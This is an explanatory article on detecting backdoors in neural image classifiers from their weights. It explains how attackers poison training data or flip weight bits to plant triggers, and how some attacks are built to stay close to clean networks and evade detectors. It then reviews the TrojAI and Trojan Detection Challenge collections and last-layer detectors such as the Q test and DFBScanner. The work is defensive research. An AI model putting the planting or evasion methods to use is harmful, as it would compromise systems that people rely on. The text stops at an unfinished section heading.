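# Detecting backdoored image classifiers from their weights

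## What is a backdoored image classifier, and where can one look for the backdoor?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a list of digits, traffic signs or flower species. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights automatically from labelled example pictures. A backdoored classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, but it returns a label chosen by an attacker (the target class) when the picture contains a pattern the attacker picked in advance (the trigger). Many papers use "trojan" to mean the same thing as "backdoor".

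In the best-known demonstration, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the researchers trained a traffic-sign system that misclassified about 90% of stop signs with a small yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the system labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Weight-based detectors try to find such a backdoor from the stored weights alone, without running the network on any image. Judging whether this can work requires knowing what the weights are and how an attack changes them.

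### From an image to class scores

A greyscale picture is a grid of brightness values, and a colour picture is three such grids. A convolutional network passes these grids through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer has filters, which are small grids of weights, often three or five cells wide. The network slides each filter across the picture. At each position it multiplies every weight by the brightness value underneath, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. The sum is large where the picture locally resembles the pattern in the filter, so a filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right produces large sums at vertical edges that are brighter on the left. The sums from each filter form a new grid, called a channel. A non-linear step follows, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer applies its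 own filters to all the channels from the previous layer.

The small digit classifier that Gu and colleagues attacked takes a 28 × 28 picture from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its first layer has 16 filters of 5 × 5 cells. A filter five cells wide fits into 24 positions along each side of the picture, so this layer produces 16 channels of 24 × 24. An averaging step halves each side to 12. The second layer has 32 filters, each spanning all 16 channels, and another averaging step leaves 32 channels of 4 × 4, or 512 numbers. A fully connected layer, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, turns these into another 512 numbers, called the feature vector. This is the network's final description of the picture before it assigns a class.

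The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional tensor, an array indexed by filter, input channel, row and column. In the digit classifier, the first tensor is 16 × 1 × 5 × 5 and holds 400 weights, and the second is 32 × 16 × 5 × 5 and holds 12,800. The fully connected layer between them and the output is far bigger, at 512 × 512, or 262,144 weights.

The last layer is a matrix with one row per class, here ten rows of 512 weights, and one bias per class. If $z$ is the feature vector, $w_k$ the row for class $k$ and $b_k$ its bias, the score (or logit) for class $k$ is

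$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k .$$

The network returns the class with the highest score. A formula called softmax, $p_k = e^{s_k} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure runs the network on a labelled picture and measures the error by the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigned to the correct class. The loss is 0.01 when $p_y$ is 0.99 and 4.6 when $p_y$ is 0.01. The procedure then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and they have no stated meaning. Two training runs from different random starts produce networks with quite different weights that classify almost equally well, so a detector cannot simply compare a suspect network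 with a clean one, weight by weight.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, give a compact definition. Let $F$ be a classifier. It has a backdoor if it labels ordinary images $x$ with high accuracy and yet there is a function $g$, the trigger, such that

$$F(g(x)) = t$$

for images $x$ of every class, where $t$ is the target class. Gu and colleagues use a wider definition, under which the attacker's label may depend on the image. Either way, two numbers describe how well an attack has worked. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that receive the label the attacker wanted.

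This definition covers only behaviour, and some networks that nobody has attacked come close to meeting it. After training, one can often find a small image change that pushes many pictures into one wrong class; researchers call the result an adversarial example, or a universal perturbation if it works across images. A badly trained network may also confuse two classes without any attack. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a large American research programme on backdoors, describes false alarms from both causes as a problem throughout the programme. A backdoor differs from these cases because somebody put it there, and a weight-based detector looks for the traces this left in the weights.

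In the BadNets recipe, the attacker tampers with the training set, which is called poisoning. She picks a trigger, for instance one bright pixel in the bottom-right corner, where MNIST pictures are always dark. She copies a random share of the training images, adds the trigger to each copy and changes its label to the one she wants. She then adds the copies to the training set and trains the network as usual, adjusting the training settings if necessary. Finally, she gives the customer the weights. The architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) stays exactly as the customer specified.

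Ordinary training then creates the backdoor. A picture of a 3 labelled 3 and a copy labelled 4 differ only in the copy's added bright pixel, so training can reduce the loss on both only by making the weights respond to that pixel. Training on the unmodified originals preserves the classifier's normal behaviour.

In one experiment, Gu and colleagues trained a network to classify every digit carrying the trigger as the next class up, so that a 3 became a 4. The backdoored network had a clean accuracy of 99.52%, compared with 99.50% for the honestly trained one, so a customer who tested both on ordinary digits would have had no reason to suspect the backdoor. The attack success rate was 99.44%. The attack still succeeded when the poisoning rate, the share of the training images that the attacker altered, was 10%. Higher rates made the trigger more reliable but reduced clean accuracy somewhat.

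Much lower poisoning rates can be enough. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added about 50 images to a face-recognition training set of some 600,000, less than one in ten thousand, and got attack success rates above 90%. Clean accuracy is not always so well preserved. In the experiments of *MDTD* (2023) on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small colour pictures in 100 classes, a clean network scored 55.69%, while a network backdoored with a small pasted trigger scored 53.01% and had an attack success rate of 95.51%. Only someone with a comparable clean network could notice this loss.

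Gu and colleagues also found that some first-layer filters in their digit classifiers appeared to recognise only the trigger. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign system, but groups of units in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present. So parts of a network can serve only the backdoor, and their location varies between networks.

### Kinds of attack

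A patch attack pastes a small pattern over part of the image. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, write it as

$$g(x) = x \odot (1-m) + p \odot m ,$$

where $p$ is the pattern, $m$ is a mask with values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. For a solid patch the mask is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues introduced the blended attack, which lays a faint pattern over the picture. The mask in the formula above then has a small value across the whole image, so a person may not notice the change.

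A whole-image filter recolours the picture, like an Instagram filter. The change to each pixel depends on the picture, so there is no fixed pattern to search for. A warp bends the image slightly and is hard to find for the same reason.

A clean-label attack alters training images but keeps their labels correct, so checking the training set for wrong labels does not reveal it. For example, the attacker can put the trigger only on images that belong to the target class, so that training associates the trigger with that class.

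Attacks also differ in which images they affect and which classes they target. An all-to-one attack causes the classifier to assign every triggered image to a single target class. An all-to-all attack gives each original class its own target, as in the digit example. Some triggers work only on images from one or two source classes. These variations matter for weight-based detection because a method that looks for one odd class has less evidence to use when every class is a target.

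Finally, an attacker can skip the training data and change the parameters directly. Gu and colleagues already allowed for an attacker who sets weights by hand. Yu and colleagues describe attacks that flip individual bits of a network in a computer's memory while it is in use, and cite one method that needs no data and plants a backdoor in a 200-class network in 73.3 milliseconds. (It is also possible to hide a backdoor in the architecture. Reese and colleagues set that case aside because a buyer can compare the network's structure with the published design.)

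### What the buyer has, and where one can look

Training a large network is expensive, so people hire others to do it or download a finished network from a public repository. This is the usual setting for backdoor detection. Fields and colleagues describe a buyer who has the file with all the weights but none of the training data. She does not know whether the network has a backdoor, and she knows nothing about the trigger if it does. She may also lack the computing power for heavy analysis, which could be why she bought the network in the first place.

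She may have her own test images, and Gu and colleagues assume that she uses them to check the network's accuracy before accepting it. As the digit example showed, this check does not protect her from a backdoor.

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, where altered images or wrong labels might stand out. A company that trains its own network on data from elsewhere can do this, but the buyer of a trained network can't, because the buyer never receives the data.

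Another place to look is the stream of images the network receives in use, where a filter can try to catch triggered images as they arrive. Fields and colleagues object that this leaves the system exposed while its owner waits for the first attack, which is hard to accept in a car or at a security gate.

A third option is to run the network before deploying it and study how it responds. The main technique is trigger reconstruction, which uses optimisation to search for a small image change that makes the network assign all images to one class. All methods that run the network or inspect the images count as input-based detectors.

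The weights are the remaining place to look. If the architecture is known, they determine what the network does with a triggered image, so they must contain the information about any backdoor. That information may still be hard to find, because there may be millions of weights and inserting the backdoor may have changed each one only slightly.

People often call weight-based detectors data-free, meaning that they need no images, but some input-based detectors are also data-free because they feed the network random noise. A weight-based detector that needs no images may still need a reference collection, a set of other networks known to be clean or backdoored, which its designers use to set its thresholds or train it. A buyer with a single file may find it harder to get a few hundred comparable networks than a few hundred photographs.

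### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each network a score, which is higher if a backdoor seems more likely, and flag networks that score above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of backdoored networks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean networks that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

The AUC, or area under the curve, removes the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two backdoored networks score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs, three are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (Some papers print the same number as a percentage, or write AUROC.)

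Cross-entropy can also score the detector. If the detector gives a clean network a probability $q$ of having a backdoor, its loss is $-\ln(1-q)$. This loss is 2.3 for $q = 0.9$, 6.9 for $q = 0.999$, and infinite for $q = 1$. The American programme used this measure at first. Reese and colleagues report that the early detectors' probabilities were often on the correct side of one half but badly calibrated, and that teams spent much effort on calibration and learned to clip extreme values. The programme later made AUC its main measure.

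AUC measures how well a detector ranks many networks, but the buyer has one network and needs a yes or a no. AUC also doesn't account for how rare backdoors are. Test collections usually contain about as many backdoored networks as clean ones. If a repository of 10,000 networks contained only 20 with backdoors, a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 19 of the 20, along with 499 clean networks.

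### Two collections of test networks

Nobody has a collection of backdoors from real attacks to test detectors on. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently appearing in the wild, and that the programme's detectors found no coordinated attack when tried on networks from public repositories. The evidence on detectors comes from networks that researchers backdoored themselves, much of it from two collections.

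TrojAI is the American programme already mentioned. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced it in 2019 and started it in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests, in rounds. In a typical round NIST trained a large set of networks, about half of them with backdoors, published one part with the answers and kept the rest on its own machines. Research teams sent in their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on the hidden networks. By the end the programme had produced 19,264 networks, for tasks that ranged from image classification to malware detection and language. Five of the detection rounds dealt with image classifiers, and Reese and colleagues list 6,479 networks for them:

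| Round | Published for training | Hidden test set | Second hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 288 |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 |

Papers often refer to the first three as Rounds 1, 2 and 3. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) explains differences between them that matter when comparing results. Round 1 networks distinguish five classes, and their triggers are coloured polygons that work on every class. Networks in Rounds 2 and 3 distinguish 5 to 25 classes, their triggers are either polygons or Instagram-style filters, and a trigger may work on one class, two classes or all of them. The networks that Fields and colleagues took from Round 2 belong to seven architecture families and have poisoning rates from 2% to 50%.

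Each image is artificial, made by pasting a foreground object, such as a traffic sign, onto a photographed background. In the early rounds, NIST trained each network from its own random initial weights. According to Reese and colleagues, this made it harder to detect backdoors from the weights. When many networks are trained starting from the same published network, a detector can subtract that network's weights and examine the difference.

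The second collection comes from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) lists the detection track as running from July to November 2022. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' own account, describes 3,000 networks for that track, half of them backdoored, split equally between training, validation and testing. All the attacks are all-to-one, half using patches and half using blended noise patterns. The networks classify images from four standard datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (like CIFAR-100, but with ten classes), CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The GTSRB networks are vision transformers, not convolutional networks like those described above, and they account for a quarter of any average over the whole competition.

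The organisers meant these backdoors to be hard to find. They started from the weights of clean networks, trained the backdoor in, and added penalties that kept the result similar to clean networks. In TrojAI, a clean starting point helped the detector, but that help depends on having the starting weights to subtract. Without them, a backdoored network kept close to clean ones is harder to tell apart from them.

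In other tracks, participants had to name the target class, locate the trigger, or build backdoors that the organisers' detectors would miss. Researchers still use the collection, but the answers for the validation and test networks remain unpublished. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) therefore uses the 250 training networks for each image dataset, and repeatedly holds back a tenth of them for testing.

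## How can the last layer reveal the target class?

The last layer is small. In the digit classifier described above, it has 5,120 weights, about 2% as many as the layer before it. When a backdoor has a single target class, the classifier must give that class the highest score on a triggered image, and in the last layer this score depends on only one row of weights and one bias. Fields and colleagues argued in 2021 that training on poisoned images tends to raise the average weight in that row. If so, a buyer can look for the target class by computing the average weight in each class's row.

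### How training changes the target row

The argument starts from the rule by which training adjusts the last layer. The loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the image's label. If the score $s_k$ rises slightly, the loss changes at the rate $p_k - 1$ when $k$ is the label and $p_k$ when it is not. Each weight in row $k$ multiplies one feature, so the rate of change for the whole row is this number times the feature vector $z$. Training moves the row in the opposite direction:

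$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \eta\,(y_k - p_k)\,z ,$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, and $y_k$ is 1 if the image has label $k$ and 0 otherwise. In practice the training procedure averages this step over a batch of images.

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the bracket is positive only for the row that matches the label. Each image therefore adds a multiple of its feature vector to the row of its own label and subtracts multiples of it from the other rows. After clean training, the row for stop signs is its random starting weights, plus multiples of many stop-sign feature vectors, minus multiples of many feature vectors from other signs.

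Now suppose the attacker puts a trigger on an image. Its feature vector changes from $z$ to $z + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the shift that the trigger causes. A small patch leaves most of the picture visible, so much of the original $z$ should survive. The attacker has labelled the image with the target class $t$, and the target row changes by

$$w_t \leftarrow w_t + \eta\,(1 - p_t)\,(z + \delta) .$$

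The attacker does this to images of every class, so training adds positive multiples of feature vectors from stop signs, speed limits and all the other classes to the target row. Any other row receives them only from its own class. If the features come out of a ReLU, none of them is negative, so each addition either raises a weight in the target row or leaves it unchanged, and the row's mean goes up.

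Consider one step with four features and $\eta = 0.1$. Let $z = (3, 0, 1, 0)$ and $\delta = (0, 0, 0, 2)$, and suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.8 and the target class 0.1. The target row gains $0.1 \times 0.9 \times (3, 0, 1, 2) = (0.27, 0, 0.09, 0.18)$, which raises its mean by 0.135. The row of the true class loses $(0.24, 0, 0.08, 0.16)$, which lowers its mean by 0.12. The remaining classes share a probability of 0.1, so the means of their rows fall by a total of 0.015. Under this rule, the changes always sum to zero across the rows, so any rise in the target row's mean comes with an equal total fall in the others.

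Fields and colleagues make three assumptions. The first is that the trigger works on images of all classes, since a trigger that works only on stop signs would add only stop-sign features to the target row. The second is that the features come from a ReLU, because negative features could lower the row's mean. The third is that training uses the cross-entropy loss, which determines the form of the weight update. They consider the last two to hold for the vast majority of networks in common use.

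The derivation gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The factor $1 - p_t$ shrinks towards zero as the network learns the trigger, so the additions shrink too. Ordinary images also push the target row down whenever the network gives the target class some probability by mistake. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the rise remains at the end of training.

### A test for one outlying row

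Row means differ somewhat in clean networks too, so a detector needs a rule for when the highest one is too high. Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q test, which the statistician Wilfrid Dixon designed for finding one outlier in a small sample. Let $C$ be the number of classes, and sort the row means from the lowest, $\bar w_{(1)}$, to the highest, $\bar w_{(C)}$. Then

$$Q = \frac{\bar w_{(C)} - \bar w_{(C-1)}}{\bar w_{(C)} - \bar w_{(1)}} .$$

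This is the gap between the two highest means, divided by the full range.

Suppose a network has eight classes, with row means of −0.020, −0.018, −0.017, −0.015, −0.014, −0.012, −0.011 and 0.015. The gap between the two largest means is 0.026 and the range is 0.035, so $Q = 0.74$. The standard 90% cut-off for eight values is 0.468, which $Q$ would exceed at most one time in ten if all eight came from one normal distribution. The test therefore flags the network and identifies the last class as the likely target. If the last mean were −0.008 instead, the gap would be 0.003 and the range 0.012, so $Q$ would be 0.25 and the test would not flag the network.

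The cut-off is 0.941 for three classes and 0.412 for ten, so the test would detect a backdoor in a three-class network only if it produced an extreme outlier. The test also checks for only one outlier. If the network above had two target classes, with row means of 0.014 and 0.015, both would be far above the other six, but the gap between them would be 0.001 and $Q$ would drop to 0.03.

The method appeals to the buyer because she needs only the file. The cut-off comes from a printed statistical table, so she doesn't need images or a reference collection.

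### The results of 2021

Fields and colleagues tried the method on 174 backdoored and 502 clean networks from Round 2 of TrojAI. According to NIST's description of the round, *image-classification-aug2020*, the design gives equal weight to triggers that work on one class, on two classes and on all classes, so about 184 of the 552 backdoored networks would be expected to have each kind. The 174 are therefore probably the networks whose triggers work on every class, as the derivation requires. If so, the results do not cover the other two thirds of the backdoored networks.

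For polygon triggers, a threshold of $Q = 0.38$ missed 2% of the backdoored networks and gave false alarms on 3.8% of the clean ones. The paper also tabulates other choices of threshold:

| Trigger | False alarms | Missed backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Polygon | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Polygon | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Polygon | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Instagram filter | 44.6% | 4.7% |
| Instagram filter | 24.3% | 9.3% |
| Instagram filter | 9.0% | 16.3% |
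| Instagram filter | 4.0% | 19.7% |

Fields and colleagues report contradictory figures for Instagram filters. In the text, they claim that a threshold of 0.3 missed 2% of these networks with 9% false alarms. In their table, the miss rate is 16.3% at 9% false alarms, and still 4.7% at 44.6% false alarms. The table is easier to believe, because they also write that more of the filter networks had low values of $Q$. In the introduction, they claim 98% detection with under 4% false alarms for the whole collection, but only the polygon results support that.

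These thresholds also differ from those in the statistical table. They are points on a curve computed from the same networks used to measure the error rates, so a buyer who had to fix her threshold in advance should expect somewhat higher error rates. For polygons the increase may be small. The eight-class cut-off of 0.468 lies between the thresholds in the second and third rows above, so it would have given false alarms on 1% to 1.8% of the clean networks and missed 4.5% to 8% of the backdoored ones.

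A high row mean might also reflect class size rather than a trigger, because poisoning adds images to the target class. Fields and colleagues checked this on GTSRB, where the classes differ greatly in size. They trained one network with a small target class (210 training images) and another with a large one (2,250). The target row stood out in both, while two clean networks trained on the same unequal classes had no notable outlier. In a larger test with the same architecture, $Q$ separated 40 backdoored networks from 20 clean ones without error, although the patches ranged from 2 × 2 to 12 × 12 pixels and sat in different corners.

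They also examined networks that the inventors of the TrojanNN attack had released. The attack takes a trained network, picks a few influential units in an inner layer, computes a trigger that strongly activates them, and retrains only part of the network. Two face-recognition networks attacked this way had a clear outlier in the target row.

The method missed the backdoor in an age classifier from the same source. Compared with a clean version, the backdoored classifier had a higher mean in the target row and lower means in the others, as the derivation predicts. But the target row's mean had started unusually low, and the increase did not make it the highest. The Q test can only compare a row with the other rows, because the buyer doesn't know what the row's mean would have been without the attack.

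### Why the mean alone is unstable

Five years later, Yu and colleagues tested the same idea on many more attacks and architectures. Their smaller collection has 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 colour pictures in 200 classes. Of these networks, 81 are vision transformers and the rest are convolutional. The mean-only test found 64.08% of the backdoored networks and raised false alarms on 11.43% of the clean ones. The researchers had favoured the test by tuning its threshold separately for each pairing of architecture and dataset. On MNIST, it found three of 20 backdoored networks and flagged 10 of 22 clean ones.

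The method did worse in a second retest, with a true positive rate of 57.78% and a false positive rate of 15.51% on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean networks. The retest appears in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a study of a detector that feeds random vectors into the last layer. It is hardly an independent check, because the two teams overlap and some of their results agree to the last decimal.

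The averages hide large differences between architectures. Both teams planted BadNets backdoors with eight different patches and several target classes. The mean-only test found the following numbers of them:

| Architecture | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 32 of 32 | 40 of 40 |
| ResNet18 | 31 of 32 | 40 of 40 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 19 of 32 | 31 of 40 |
| CNN6 (a plain network with six convolutional layers) | 1 of 32 | 34 of 40 |
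| VGG16 | 1 of 32 | 18 of 40 |
| PreactResNet18 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 40 |

All of these are patch attacks with one target class, the case the method should handle best. A buyer could rely on the test for a GoogleNet, at least for such patches, but would learn nothing from it about a PreactResNet18.

To see why, consider what a successful attack requires of the last layer. The target class must beat every other class $j$ by some margin $c > 0$ when the feature vector is $z + \delta$. Yu and colleagues write this condition as

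$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot z \;+\; (w_t - w_j)\cdot \delta \;+\; (b_t - b_j) \;\ge\; c \quad \text{for every } j \neq t .$$

The first term is the original picture's contribution. When $j$ is the picture's true class, this term is normally negative, because the network classifies the clean picture correctly. The trigger's shift and the biases together have to outweigh it.

Suppose the true class leads the target class by 8 points on the clean picture, and the margin is 1. The other two terms must then supply 9 points. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the trigger have no effect on the true class's score and let the biases start equal. The trigger then contributes

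$$w_t \cdot \delta = \lVert w_t \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert \cos\varphi ,$$

where $\lVert w_t \rVert$ is the norm (the length) of the target row, $\lVert \delta \rVert$ is the length of the shift and $\varphi$ is the angle between them. With a norm of 4, a shift of length 3 and a cosine of 0.25, this comes to 3 points, which leaves 6 to find.

Training could triple the norm of the row. It could instead turn the row towards $\delta$ until the cosine is 0.75, which may take large changes to only a few weights. Or it could add 6 to the target's bias. Any of these changes would satisfy the condition in this simplified case, but their effects on the row mean are very different. Tripling every weight triples the mean, so a negative mean becomes more negative. Turning the row raises some weights and may lower others, so the mean may hardly change. Changing the bias does not affect the row mean.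 Training can also make $\delta$ longer by changing earlier layers, and then the last layer needs to change less.

Real training produces a mix of these changes, because each of them also affects clean images. A much higher bias, for example, would make the model assign clean images to the target class. Yu and colleagues expect a large shift to make the target row longer and better aligned with $\delta$. If the shift is small, lengthening the row has little effect, and they expect changes in a few components or in the bias.

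They examined several CIFAR-10 networks to see which of these had happened. In a ResNet18 with a blended trigger, the target row's weights were not notably high, but its bias was the largest of all. In a GoogleNet with the same kind of trigger, the target row's median weight was ordinary and only its upper quartile stood out. In two PreactResNet18 networks attacked with nearly invisible triggers, the target row had a longer and heavier tail of low weights. This lowered the row's centre, so a test that looks for the highest mean cannot find it.

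The ReLU assumption may explain part of the trouble with PreactResNet18. Yu, Yin and colleagues report that the features reaching the last layer are non-negative in VGG, GoogleNet and ResNet, while normalisation layers can produce features of both signs. PreactResNet18 applies its ReLUs before the convolutions, so negative features may well reach the last layer. But the assumption cannot explain every failure, because VGG16 has non-negative features and the test still found only one of its 32 patch backdoors on CIFAR-10. On the same dataset, the test found all ten VGG16 networks backdoored with Adaptive-patch, an attack designed to keep the features of triggered images close to those of clean ones. The result can therefore depend on the attack even when the architecture and dataset are the same.

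The norm of the row is not a dependable substitute. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) examined networks trained far beyond the point where they stop making errors on the training set. In clean networks trained this way, the rows of the last layer tend towards equal norms, and the angles between them become equal and as wide as possible, a pattern called neural collapse. Backdoors disturbed this symmetry, and in CIFAR-10 tests on ResNet18 the target row was consistently shorter than the others. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the largest norm was among the best single clues to the target class in most architectures. The two results suggest that the direction of the effect depends on how the network was trained.

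A row's norm can fall while its mean rises, so a smaller norm does not contradict the 2021 derivation. For example, if (3, −3, 3, −3) became (1, 1, 1, 1), its norm would fall from 6 to 2 and its mean would rise from 0 to 1.

The unevenness of the row norms also varies too much between datasets to serve as a universal measure. Gu, Javidi and colleagues measured it by dividing the standard deviation of the norms by their average. On CIFAR-100, this ratio was 0.009 for a clean network and 0.053 for one with a poisoning rate of 5%. On GTSRB, whose classes differ in size, the ratio was already 0.18 for the clean network and rose to 0.22 at the same poisoning rate. A threshold that separated the two CIFAR-100 networks would therefore flag both GTSRB networks.

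### Combining 62 scores

Yu and colleagues concluded that a detector should measure many properties of the last layer and learn which ones matter for a given kind of network. Their detector, DFBScanner, begins with 12 numbers for each class, which they call indicators. These fall into four families:

| Family | Indicators for each class |
|---|---|
| Distribution of the weights | mean; absolute value of the mean; variance; standard deviation |
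| Size of the row | average absolute weight; norm; "energy", a softmax of the average squared weight |
| Bias | bias alone; bias plus the sum of the weights; rescaled bias plus rescaled mean |
| Relation to other classes | average cosine distance from the other rows; "certainty", which rises with the sum of the weights |

The first two families detect changes in the mean and length of a row, and the third detects a raised bias. Cosine distance can detect a row that points in an unusual direction. Some indicators overlap heavily. Variance and standard deviation always rank the classes in the same order as each other, and so do norm and energy.

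An indicator is useful mainly for showing how far one class lies from the rest, so the detector computes four further scores from each indicator. The first is the z-score, which is the distance from the mean over all classes in standard deviations. The second is the absolute distance from that mean divided by the full range. The last two measure how far a class lies above or below the usual outlier limits, which are 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile and below the lower quartile.

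The eight row means from the Q test, for example, have an average of −0.0115 and a standard deviation of about 0.0104, so the outlying mean of 0.015 has a z-score of about 2.5. Its distance from the average is 0.76 of the range. The upper limit for outliers is about −0.0035, and the outlying mean exceeds it by 0.0185. In the harmless version, where the highest mean is −0.008, no class exceeds the limit.

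Each class has twelve indicators, and each indicator has four further scores, which makes 60 numbers. Two versions of a combined score for the mean and the bias bring the total to 62.

Many of these scores are redundant, and some make detection worse for a particular architecture. To choose among them, Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks for calibration. They ran four standard selection procedures on these networks, including logistic regression with a penalty that forces most coefficients to zero. They kept the subset with the best F1 score, which is high when a detector finds most backdoors and raises few false alarms, and preferred smaller subsets where possible. They made this selection once for all networks together, once for each dataset, and once for each pairing of architecture and dataset.

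To examine a network, DFBScanner rescales the chosen scores to lie between 0 and 1 and averages them for each class. This gives a list $s$ with one number per class. The calibration stage has already produced the same kind of list for clean networks, and their average is $\bar s$. The detector computes the cosine similarity

$$\mathrm{sim}(s, \bar s) = \frac{s \cdot \bar s}{\lVert s \rVert \, \lVert \bar s \rVert}$$

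and flags the network if the result is below a threshold, also set on the calibration collection. Only then does it name a target, the class with the highest number in $s$.

Suppose there are four classes and the clean average is (0.40, 0.50, 0.45, 0.50). A clean network with the list (0.45, 0.45, 0.50, 0.50) has a similarity of 0.996 to this average. A network with the list (0.20, 0.20, 0.90, 0.30) has a similarity of 0.80, so a threshold of 0.9 would flag it, and the third class would be the suspected target.

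The comparison covers all classes at once, so it does not depend on finding a single outlier and can also work on all-to-all attacks. Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner on 120 networks with all-to-all backdoors on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and it flagged all of them.

The comparison matches scores class by class, so the clean networks used to compute $\bar s$ must have the same classes in the same order as the network the buyer wants to check. She can train these clean networks herself, given time and computing power, if the network was trained on a public dataset, but not if it was trained on a supplier's private images.

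### How well the combined scores work

On the collection of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, the four versions of DFBScanner performed as follows:

| Selection of scores | True positives | False positives | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 62 | 95.92% | 4.23% | 728 ms |
| One selection for all networks | 96.25% | 2.86% | 720 ms |
| One per dataset | 96.83% | 1.90% | 133 ms |
| One per architecture and dataset | 97.17% | 0.95% | 1.06 ms |

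Even without selection, the detector finds far more backdoored networks than the mean-only test, which found 64.08% of those in the same set. Selection adds few true positives and mainly reduces running time and false alarms. The times are for an ordinary processor and exclude loading the file.

The false-positive rate of 0.95% is a rough estimate because it represents only two of 210 clean networks. Yu and colleagues also ran the best version on the full collection from which they had drawn the smaller one, with 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks. The true-positive rate was almost the same at 97.22%, again in about 1 ms per network. The false-positive rate rose to 4.19%, or 16 clean networks, which is a better guide to what a user should expect because the sample is larger. Nine of the 16 were CIFAR-10 networks and six were TinyImageNet networks, about 7% of the clean networks on each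 dataset.

Most of DFBScanner's weak results come from CIFAR-10. It found every backdoor in ResNet18 and GoogleNet, and 99% in PreactResNet18, where the row mean had been useless against patches, but only 80% in VGG16 and 66% in CNN6. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the several fully connected layers at the end of these two networks, which can spread the backdoor's effect across layers and leave a weaker trace in the last one. They think a larger number of classes reduces the problem. On GTSRB, which has more classes, the detection rates for the same two architectures were 96.5% and 98.6%. On the eight patches from the earlier test, DFBScanner found 332 of 360 backdoored networks, and 24 of the 28 it missed were CNN6 networks on CIFAR-10.

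DFBScanner detected more attacks that edit the weights directly than the mean-only test did. In 40 CIFAR-10 networks backdoored by flipping bits, the mean-only test found 24 and DFBScanner found all 40, with no false alarms from either. The norm or the energy of the row was enough to identify these networks. The data-free attack mentioned earlier left a high mean in ResNet18 but not in VGG16, so the mean-only test caught all 32 ResNet18 networks but only one of the 32 VGG16 networks, while DFBScanner caught all 64.

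All these figures come from networks with the same datasets and architectures as the calibration collection and, in the main experiments, the same attacks. Yu and colleagues tested how much the choice of attacks matters by calibrating on a random half of them for each pairing of architecture and dataset. On the full collection, the true-positive rate then fell from 90.16% to 88.17% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.21% to 96.79% on TinyImageNet, and it stayed the same on GTSRB. So the detector still works fairly well on attacks left out of calibration. The experiment does not test an architecture or dataset missing from the collection.

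The researchers also tested detection without labelled networks to calibrate the threshold and the clean average. Someone checking a public repository might have many networks with the same architecture and dataset, nearly all of them clean. To simulate this, the researchers put one, two or three backdoored networks in each group, compared every network's scores with those of the others, and flagged the networks whose scores differed most from the rest. This found all 18 backdoored networks when each group had one, and 51 of 54 when each group had three. It wrongly flagged at most one clean CIFAR-10 network in 126.

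## What do the norms and singular values of inner layers show?

Much of a backdoor can be in the earlier layers, in which case a test of the last layer's rows may miss it. The inner layers are harder to inspect because their rows do not correspond to classes. They are also harder to compare across networks. Two training runs can produce similar filters in a different order, so filter 17 in one network has no particular relation to filter 17 in another.

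Many detectors therefore describe each inner layer by numbers that do not depend on the order of its filters. The simplest is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Singular values give more detail, but they require a matrix, and a convolutional layer stores its weights in a four-dimensional tensor.

### Turning filters into a matrix

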